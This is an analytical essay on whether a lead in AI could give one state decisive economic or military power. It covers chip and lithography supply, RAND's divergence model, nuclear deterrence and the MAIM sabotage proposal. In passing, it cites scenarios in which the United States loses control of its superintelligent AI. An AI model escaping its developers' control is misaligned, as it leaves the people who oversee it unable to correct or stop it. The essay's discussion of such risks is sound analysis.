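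Some figures do suggest that output is growing. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's super-nodes, which link many Ascend 910C chips into one system. If each has 384 chips, as the standard model does, that would be about 400,000 chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has also moved its next generation of chips forward from late 2027 to the first quarter, and promises to double computing power with each generation.

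Huawei's chips are still weaker than Nvidia's, and the company can't make enough of them. Its rotating chairman Eric Xu has ruled out large exports for now because demand in China exceeds supply. The leading Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia chips for training. Linking many weaker chips together helps, but it wastes time and energy, because data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that Huawei's system needed about twice as much silicon as Nvidia's for the same performance, even with wafers from TSMC.

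### Chinese lithography

Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip industry. The United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so Chinese fabs make their best chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light. To print fine details with DUV, a fab has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. According to Patel, all of China's capacity for its more advanced chips relied on ASML's DUV machines as of March 2026.

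That dependence has begun to shrink. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV, for limited commercial use. Patel was sure that China would have a fully domestic supply of DUV machines by 2030 and guessed, with little confidence, that it might build around 100 a year. ASML, by comparison, can make about 130 immersion machines a year.

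EUV will take longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited a light source at a fair but did not switch it on. The startup says the source reaches 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of around 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The startup's source is years from viability, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Jo (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about China's overall EUV progress in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

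Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to make many of them. ASML needed another five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If China took as long, it would mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines only in the mid-2030s. It could be faster, because it knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it before. Money is not a major obstacle. The forecaster romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, puts ASML's research spending from 2000 to 2024 at about $30 billion. In that scenario, China moves twice as fast as ASML did and masters EUV production between 2030 and 2032. After talking to experts, romeo came to think it would probably take longer.

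Western policy affects the date in two opposite ways. China still accounted for 23 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Stopping those sales would slow China's fabs now, but it would also give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy and improve Chinese machines. ASML's finance chief has made this argument against the MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, though the company has sales to protect. Stanford University has no such interest, and its review also predicts that containment will hold China back in the short term and make it less vulnerable to Western pressure later.

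### Who gains from which loop

The software loop favours whoever already owns the most chips and has the best algorithms, which today means a few American companies. Power would be more spread out in the chip-technology loop. An American company whose AI had invented a much better chip would still need firms in allied countries to make it. It would also struggle to train AI to replace those firms, because much of what their engineers know isn't written down. The allies could therefore ask for a good share of the gains. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the production at once.

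Better chip technology might help China too. EUV protects the American-led coalition only as long as nobody finds another way to print advanced chips. If AI found one, China would no longer have to repeat 20 years of work at ASML, and Chinese AI is only months behind. The coalition might still develop the new method first, but it would lose its largest advantage over China. Forethought gives the United States and its allies the main role in this loop, which is reasonable if AI improves existing methods but less certain if AI replaces them.

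In the chip-production loop, the advantage goes to countries that can build factories, power plants and robots quickly. Forethought names China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base, permissive rules, or both. China also has plenty of robots and electricity. But new fabs need lithography machines, and until China can make good ones in large numbers, its skill at building would mostly give it more fabs for older kinds of chips.

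The United States is also trying to rebuild its chip industry. Its share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021. According to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), spending on fab equipment in the Americas will more than double by 2029. New fabs would make the country less dependent on Taiwan, but they would still need ASML's machines.

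### Do fast timelines favour America?

Many people in AI sum all this up in a rule about timelines, meaning the time left until AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. The best-known version comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who said in his interview with Dylan Patel (no relation), "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." Dylan Patel agreed only in part, answering that he didn't know what fast timelines meant and that the United States could win without AGI.

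His own argument was about whether American companies' investment in data centres, nearly a trillion dollars in 2026, will pay off. If it does, they can buy still more compute and China can't keep up, even if nobody builds AGI. If the returns are mediocre, China gets time to build its own complete chip industry and eventually produces more than the West. He also expected the best American models to increase their lead, partly because companies increasingly sell finished work instead of showing their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder. That has not happened yet among public models, where China's lag has barely changed in a year.

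The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of the date. It expected the crucial period to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would still be catching up. It wrote that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s. With mediocre enforcement of export controls, China might make large numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to tools and components, could delay that until the late 2030s. Developments since then fit the forecast fairly well, as China has its first immersion DUV machines in production but no EUV machine in use.

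The rule confuses when a takeoff starts with how fast it goes. In romeo's scenario, the two futures branch off in 2032, once AI can outperform the best human programmers. In one, AI reaches superintelligence within months, while the United States still has more chips, but the United States then loses control of its AI, so it hardly wins. In the other, that step takes about 18 months by default, and China edges ahead because it has more researchers and can build more robots, which then build more chips. So a late takeoff could still be too fast for China's factories to matter, and an early one could be slow enough for them to decide the result.

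| | Takeoff lasts months | Takeoff lasts many years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts before about 2030 | Favours the United States, which owns most of the chips | The United States leads at first, and China has time to build |
| Starts after about 2035 | Favours whoever has more chips by then | Favours China, if it has mastered EUV |

The speed of progress also affects whether a lead in software becomes a lead in chip factories. Forethought describes a rapid scenario in which software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months. AI that good might find much quicker ways to build fabs, which would give the country that led in software a head start in chips too. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots build more fabs. A one-year lead in AI models would hardly matter in that case, because the follower would have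 many years to build its own factories.

The stronger half of the rule is that an early, fast takeoff favors America, since nobody can build a chip industry in a few months. But it assumes that American companies use their chips at least as effectively as a Chinese national project would, and that China doesn't steal the best model. With a stolen model and 15 percent of the world's chips, China could run about a fifth as many copies as the United States. That is a serious disadvantage, but much better for China than having no such AI.

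The coalition's factories keep growing too, which weakens the long-run case for China. China can catch up only if its compute grows faster than America's. If American compute doubled every year, China would close a five-to-one gap in about seven years by growing its compute two and a half times a year, or in four by tripling it. It would probably have to sustain that growth with worse machines for most of that time.

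Export controls also take effect at different speeds. A ban on selling chips reduces, within about a year, the compute that Chinese laboratories can buy. A ban on selling lithography tools takes years to have its full effect, because the fabs that would have used them would not have been running until then. If the decisive period comes before 2030, controls on chips matter most, because new limits on tools would come too late to make much difference. If it comes in the mid-2030s, limits on tools matter more, but so does the risk that they will have pushed China into building its own.

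## A model of when a head start fades and when it grows

A country that earns more from AI can buy more chips, run more AI on them and use the experience to improve its models. In RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, the economist Tobias Sytsma puts these links into equations to work out when an early lead shrinks and when it grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance. "Decisive economic advantage" refers only to income, not to whether the leader could make other countries obey it.

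### Three gaps that feed each other

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which start out equal. During a head start, outside boosts give the leader better AI, wider use of AI in its economy and more hardware to run it on. These boosts fade when the head start ends, and from then on the gaps in AI quality, use and hardware change only through their effects on themselves and each other.

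Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. It is 0 when the two are equal, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much and 4.6 when it has 100 times as much. Let Δx be the gap in technology quality, Δz the gap in deployment (how much labour AI adds across the economy), Δh the gap in hardware and Δy the gap in income per person. With plentiful hardware, they change each year as follows:

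change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

change in Δz = λz·Δz + ρ·Δx

change in Δh = λh·Δh + μ·Δy

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap grows by itself (or shrinks, if negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the leader's AI | 0 to 1 |
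| ρ | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means a gap closes by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader's methods or builds its own data centres. If λx is −0.14, half the technology gap disappears in about five years unless something else keeps it open. The other terms widen the gaps. Wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI (β), better AI is useful for more jobs (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

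If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage pulls Δz back towards Δh at a speed set by τ. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If the leader becomes twice as productive as the follower and its firms invest quickly, the leader soon has twice the follower's income. If its firms invest slowly, the leader's income is only 62 percent higher at first, because capital accounts for 30 percent of output in the model and has not yet grown.

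### Widening without an intelligence explosion

If λx is above zero, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the technology gap widens on its own. RAND counts every such case as an intelligence explosion. But even when all three λs are negative, the gaps can grow if they widen one another faster than they close.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader has a deployment gap of 1. What it learns from this deployment can sustain a technology gap of β divided by the size of λx. That technology gap in turn can sustain a deployment gap of βρ/(λxλz). If the result is larger than 1, the leader comes out of the loop further ahead than it went in, so the gaps diverge when

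βρ > λxλz

RAND calls this loop the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more from it and earn more. In this hardware-reinvestment loop, the gaps diverge when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

RAND gives values for several imagined futures. In one, called "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. When hardware is scarce, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the gaps close. In another, called "development flywheel", the λs are −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps widen even though each would close by itself.

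The "stable gap" future is stable only because hardware is scarce. Its ρ is 0.4, so with plentiful hardware βρ would be 0.08, well above the 0.0225 on the other side. The gap would then grow until the leader ran short of chips.

The equations also show how quickly a head start fades or grows. The table assumes that hardware is scarce, investment is fast, and the gaps have reached their long-run proportions.

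| Leader's income at the start | "Stable gap" after 10 years | After 20 years | "Development flywheel" after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above the follower's | 8% above | 6% above | 56% above | 8 times |
| Twice the follower's | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 25 times | 3.7 million times |

Convergence can be very slow. In this future, which the model classes as convergent, a leader with twice the follower's income is still more than 50 percent richer 20 years later. Divergence is very fast because the model measures gaps as logarithms. In "development flywheel" the logarithm of the income ratio doubles about every four and a half years. Each doubling squares the ratio, so the leader goes from twice the follower's income to 4 times, then 16, then 256, a path no real economy could follow for long.

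### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the parameters' true values, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with random ones. The ranges for the λs come partly from earlier technologies. For deployment, RAND used the four years that smartphones took to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. It had no such precedent for β and ρ and let them take any value from 0 to 1.

In the model, a head start is a period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in which the leader gets an extra push, not the number of months it is ahead. The push adds between 0 and 1 a year to each gap, on the logarithmic scale. With an average push of 0.5, a 3-month head start puts the leader about 13 percent ahead on each measure, and a 24-month head start puts it ahead by a factor of 2.7, before any feedback.

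RAND counted how many runs converged and how many reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. To reach that gap, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. With a 100-fold gap, 10 percent of the leader's income, if spent on hardware, would equal everything the follower produced in ten years.

| Head start | Converges, fast investment | Converges, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
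|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The remaining runs diverged more slowly. RAND puts their average income gap after 20 years at 30 percent. That must be a typical value, not a mean, because about one run in a hundred ended with a gap between 50-fold and 100-fold.

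The 100-fold gap was reached in 2,024 runs, and 96 percent of them had an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80 of the others. The development flywheel drove only two, because a leader that deploys AI that fast soon runs short of hardware. In RAND's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took three years.

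These shares depend on the range RAND chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about 62 percent of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress. Those runs all diverge, because a positive λx satisfies both conditions whatever the other values are. At most about 38 percent of the runs could have converged.

Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, about 840 converged and only 82, or about 5 percent, reached the 100-fold gap. If RAND had drawn λx only from the negative part of its range, its headline figure would have been about 5 percent instead of about 50. In the model, a country could still gain a decisive economic advantage without an intelligence explosion, but most combinations of values don't lead to an extreme advantage within 20 years.

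### What a longer head start changes

Lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changes the share of runs that converge, but it raises the share that reach a 100-fold gap by 16 percentage points with fast investment and by almost 20 with slow investment. So the length of a head start affects how large the gap becomes more than whether it opens.

Neither condition for divergence in the equations contains the size of the lead, so a 1 percent lead grows or fades under the same conditions as a 100 percent lead. A larger initial lead only makes the gap reach a given size sooner. With the "development flywheel" values, a leader that starts with twice the follower's income needs about 12 years to reach a 100-fold gap, and one that starts 10 percent ahead needs about 25. Both gaps keep growing, but the simulation stops before the second one reaches 100-fold.

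If the feedback is weak, a country a few months ahead therefore gains little by extending its lead by a few more months. It would gain more by slowing the copying of its technology or learning more from the AI it already uses.

The result might not hold if there are thresholds. If copying became less effective as the gap grew, as Bostrom suggested, a long head start could open a gap that a short one would not. RAND mentions the opposite possibility, that catching up gets easier as the gap grows because there is more to imitate. The gap would then stop growing at some very high level.

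### How strong the feedback would have to be

Both conditions depend on β, the rate at which a country's AI improves through use. Suppose the leader's use of AI gives it twice as much effective labour per person as the follower has. If β is 0.9, as in "development flywheel", the leader's technology would improve by about 87 percent relative to the follower's in a year, before any copying. If β is 0.2, the gain would be 15 percent.

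Models can learn from use. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned language models on earlier versions' outputs that users had selected. The later versions planned much better than the original models and found much longer plans. This is evidence that β can be above zero for one kind of task, but not that it is near 0.9 for a whole economy.

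Using AI may also improve the firms that use it rather than the models themselves. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that a firm gets better at fitting a model to its own work, while the underlying model stays the same. The leader's firms would still benefit, but if use added nothing to the national technology gap, β would be zero and neither loop could widen the gaps by itself. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a similar threshold in competition between AI companies, where the strength of the data flywheel determines whether several companies survive or one takes the whole market.

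The hardware loop also requires heavy spending. RAND's range for μ corresponds to spending 0.3 to 10 percent of national output a year on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) uses a broader measure and estimates 1.8 percent for the whole year, rising to 2.8 percent in 2028. More than four fifths of the values RAND draws at random for μ correspond to spending above 1.8 percent.

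In "development flywheel", μ is at the top of the range. If everything else stays the same and hardware is scarce, the gaps diverge only when μ is above about 0.036, which RAND converts to spending of 3.6 percent of output. The United States spends less than that, though it could reach that level in a few years if the boom continued.

The speed of copying matters just as much. At RAND's fastest rate, a λx of −0.30, half of the technology gap closes in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that copies fast enough to close about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, or half of it in six and a half months. At that rate, the right side of the condition for "development flywheel" would rise from 0.02 to about 0.13, above the 0.09 on the left, and the gaps would slowly close.

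The two rates measure somewhat different things, because Gan models the abilities of the best AI and RAND models the technology of a whole economy. Gan also chose the rate to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Still, rivals have been matching American models within months, so copying in AI looks closer to Gan's rate than to RAND's. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers improve more in the abilities where they lag, so companies seem to catch up in a similar way.

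### The top of the range

The value of 0.50 at the top of RAND's range for λx comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. They had found that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. RAND supposed that automated research would make the leader four times as fast, that half of the software progress would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the advantage would survive copying:

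0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The figure seems to be in the wrong place in the equation. A leader that is always four times as fast would add 0.53 to the technology gap each year, whatever the gap's size, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The equation understates the leader's gain when the gap is smaller than that and increasingly overstates it when the gap is larger.

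Suppose the leader's technology starts out 10 percent better. If the gap grows by 0.53 a year, the leader's technology is about 220 times as good after ten years. If λx is 0.5, it is 1.4 million times as good after ten years. After 20 years the ratio has more than 900 digits, which is far above the trillionfold limit that Forethought estimates for AI software.

RAND describes its linear equations as an approximation near a starting point and warns against reading the results as forecasts. That is a fair defence of the divergence tests, which only check whether a small gap starts to grow. The defence is weaker for the count of 100-fold gaps, because those runs apply the equations far from the starting point.

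### Perfect substitutes and closed economies

RAND assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix, it relaxes this assumption, so the economic gain from adding more AI depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. RAND finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, and concludes that the result comes close to perfect substitution once a country uses a great deal of AI.

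That is true only if σ is above 1. Suppose AI does 16 times as much work as people do, and a country doubles the amount of work AI does. With perfect substitution, effective labour rises by 94 percent, and if σ is 2, it rises by 77 percent. If σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for substitution between tasks, it rises by less than 0.1 percent, because the work that still needs people limits the total. A leader could then deploy far more AI than its rival and get almost no extra income to spend on hardware.

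The two blocs also don't trade, apart from whatever copying the λs represent. A leader that sold AI services abroad would help the follower use more AI, which would narrow the deployment gap. Those sales might also weaken the follower's reasons to build its own AI. The model has no third countries, so it can't include the condition in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that a leader needs more than half of world output.

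The model also leaves out population, because it compares income per person. If China were the follower, with four times as many people as the United States, a 100-fold gap in income per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output. Countries pay for their armies out of total output, so the 25-fold gap is the relevant one for military power, though it would still be enormous.

### If the follower tries to stop it

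RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times its income. It took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, changed some of the values at that point, and ran them again.

One policy, full-stack denial, represents tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains and data centres. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λx by 0.04 and makes hardware shortages more severe. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. It mainly weakens the link from better AI to wider use. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

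| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. Some of the cases counted as prevention may also be delays, since a run that would have reached the gap in year 21 counts as prevented. The figures for runs without an explosion are based on only about 80 runs.

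The 12 percent figure for strong denial depends on how much the policy lowers λx. RAND models a reduction of 0.06, but λx averages at least 0.25 in runs with an intelligence explosion, so AI progress usually remains self-reinforcing. Controls that cut λx by 0.3 would succeed far more often. RAND has therefore shown that a modest reduction in self-reinforcing progress does little, but not that a follower could never stop an intelligence explosion.

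RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial is almost as effective there if the follower waits a while, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

The 93 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with RAND's definition, under which an economic advantage is decisive only if no feasible policy of the follower can restore the balance. If strong denial is feasible, most of the advantages that arose without an intelligence explosion were not decisive, at least at a fivefold gap.

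Whether full-stack denial is feasible depends on who controls the supplies. It looks much like American export controls, but in the simulations the weaker side imposes it on a rival with five times its income. China could do part of this today by withholding refined minerals, but it has no peaceful way to stop ASML or TSMC from supplying American companies. In the model, neither bloc can attack or blockade the other.

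## From a lead in AI to power over other states

The blocs in RAND's model can't fight, but the main rivals of the United States have nuclear weapons. To dominate one of them, a country leading in AI would have to disarm it or threaten it credibly before it caught up or struck back. The United States was in a stronger position from July 1945 to August 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb and no rival could retaliate in kind, but it did not gain lasting dominance.

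### The atomic monopoly

The United States had just nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, because a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

In May 1949 a military committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and had kept fighting. The committee also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East. That army was large enough to hold western Europe hostage even before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

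American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. Joseph Stalin seems to have counted on this. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 and kept the blockade up for almost 11 months. President Truman responded with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain, but the bombers could not carry atomic weapons.

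Espionage shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

The United States kept its lead in nuclear warheads long after it lost its monopoly. In 1960 it still had more than ten times as many as the Soviet Union. But a small number of Soviet warheads could destroy American cities, so the extra American ones did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

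### How AI differs from the bomb

The best reason to think that an AI lead could succeed where the atomic monopoly failed is that AI might help invent the next weapon, which the atomic bomb did not do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. At ten times the normal pace of research, four years would bring 40 years of military progress. AI might also find hidden weapons and stop missiles, whereas the bomb could only destroy.

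Other differences make an AI lead harder to use. In 1945 no other state had nuclear weapons, but China now has hundreds of warheads and Russia has thousands. If the leading state disarmed China, it would still face Russia's warheads.

AI progress is also hard to see from outside. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that no such filter will detect the first superintelligence. The follower might therefore learn too late that it is in danger, and the leader can't be sure how far ahead it is.

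A threat works only if the other side believes it. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but a state that had learned to find its rival's submarines would struggle to prove it without helping the rival hide them better.

### What a first strike would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, see three ways a state leading in AI might take that ability away from a rival. They think AI could help with each but doubt it would be enough.

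| The leader's aim | How AI might help | What the rival still has |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every weapon at once | By combining sensor data to narrow the search for submarines and mobile launchers | Quiet submarines in a vast ocean, decoys, jamming, camouflage |
| Cut leaders off from their forces | By finding weaknesses in computer networks | Deep bunkers, backup networks, orders given in advance |
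| Stop the missiles that survive | By predicting their paths and telling warheads from decoys | Large salvoes, cheap decoys, other means of delivery |

Near-certainty of destroying every launcher is very hard to achieve. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the leader has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 percent sure of getting all 100, it would have to be 99.99 percent sure of each. The errors would not actually be independent, because one good decoy could fool the same AI many times. Missing even one submarine could be a disaster, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

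The leader can also rehearse only parts of such an attack, because practising against a rival's real submarines and command networks all at once would look like starting a war. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and would then risk the country by acting on it.

Some strategists argue that a strike that destroyed most of a rival's weapons, but not all of them, would still be valuable, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy calls this a long-standing view in the US government, though most academics reject it. The ability to carry out such a strike could make American threats more credible in a crisis. But in the strongest form of the argument, the state that leads in AI wins with almost no losses, and a state that expected to lose two cities would be far from that position.

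A much richer state has only limited power over a rival that can retaliate. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output, yet they can't make it give up what it cares about most. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends more on which side will run greater risks than on which is stronger. North Korea is a somewhat special case, because it can also shell Seoul and borders China. Even without nuclear weapons, a weaker side can outlast a stronger one, as North Vietnam and the Taliban did against the United States.

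### If progress is very fast

The main reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that they assume the rival has time to adapt. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, the leader might find the rival's submarines before anyone had thought of a new way to hide them. The rival might not even notice, because better analysis of data the leader already collects would leave no trace, unlike a new missile shield.

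Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion if AI created new threats faster than states could respond to them. But they think some obstacles would remain. AI can't change the laws of physics, armed forces would still need time to test a new system and rewrite their plans, and a president would still have to decide to use it. Meanwhile, the rival could protect itself with simple measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

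*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that disarming a nuclear power has so far been impossible mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making weapons about tenfold. The leader could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than a rival could build missiles. More accurate weapons would also kill fewer people, which might weaken the taboo on using them.

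The numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor needs a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI eliminated both costs, total costs would fall by only about 50 to 70 percent. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. This is possible, since many space components are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them, but it would take longer.

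AI would help states both find weapons and hide them. The Modern War Institute expects AI to produce better decoys, fake signals and false images, so a decisive advantage might be brief and hard to recognise. This uncertainty could discourage an attack, but it could also frighten a government into putting its forces on higher alert.

### What rivals can do first

A follower that saw the danger coming could act before the leader finished. It could make alliances, as both sides did after 1945. China, for example, could move closer to Russia, which has a far larger arsenal. China could also build more warheads and disperse them. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while but become too expensive if the leader could build interceptors more cheaply than China could build missiles.

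The follower could also attack the leader's chip supply. China could blockade Taiwan and stop most of the world's production of advanced chips without capturing any factories. Capturing them would help China much less, since they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. A blockade could stop an American lead that takes years to grow, but it would do little against a lead that comes from rapid software progress on chips already in American data centres.

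Preventive war is another possibility. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war before it built its own. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and raised the idea with Moscow. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. So a government can expect a rival to become dangerous and still decide that war would be worse.

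Limited attacks are more common, but they usually delay a programme rather than end it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then started a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making such attacks the basis of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

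The proposal includes a ladder of responses:

1. A state spies on the rival's AI project.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by degrading a training run.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks.
4. It attacks them with missiles or other physical weapons.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this situation. They argue that a state can't protect a very large AI project. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain in advance what they would attack, build data centres away from cities and let others inspect them. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking ordinary commercial AI. AI systems might eventually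 do the inspections and report only whether a project had broken the rules.

They use the same reasoning against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites would spot the site, and many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. China would have no reason to wait to respond until the project had succeeded or its builders had lost control of their AI, so a race for dominance could provoke a reaction that defeats it.

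A state that threatens sabotage needs a clear red line, but AI progress doesn't have one. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply in 2026, but it isn't obvious at what percentage China should have acted. The same chips and models also serve ordinary customers, so a state can't easily attack only the dangerous work.

Rivals also can't see progress clearly. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on. That may be true, but stolen messages might not settle a question that METR couldn't settle with inside access.

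Rivals could also have very little warning. If the leader were only three months ahead when its research took off, a rival government might need most of that time to agree on what was happening. It could act earlier, on weaker evidence, but then it would sometimes attack harmless projects.

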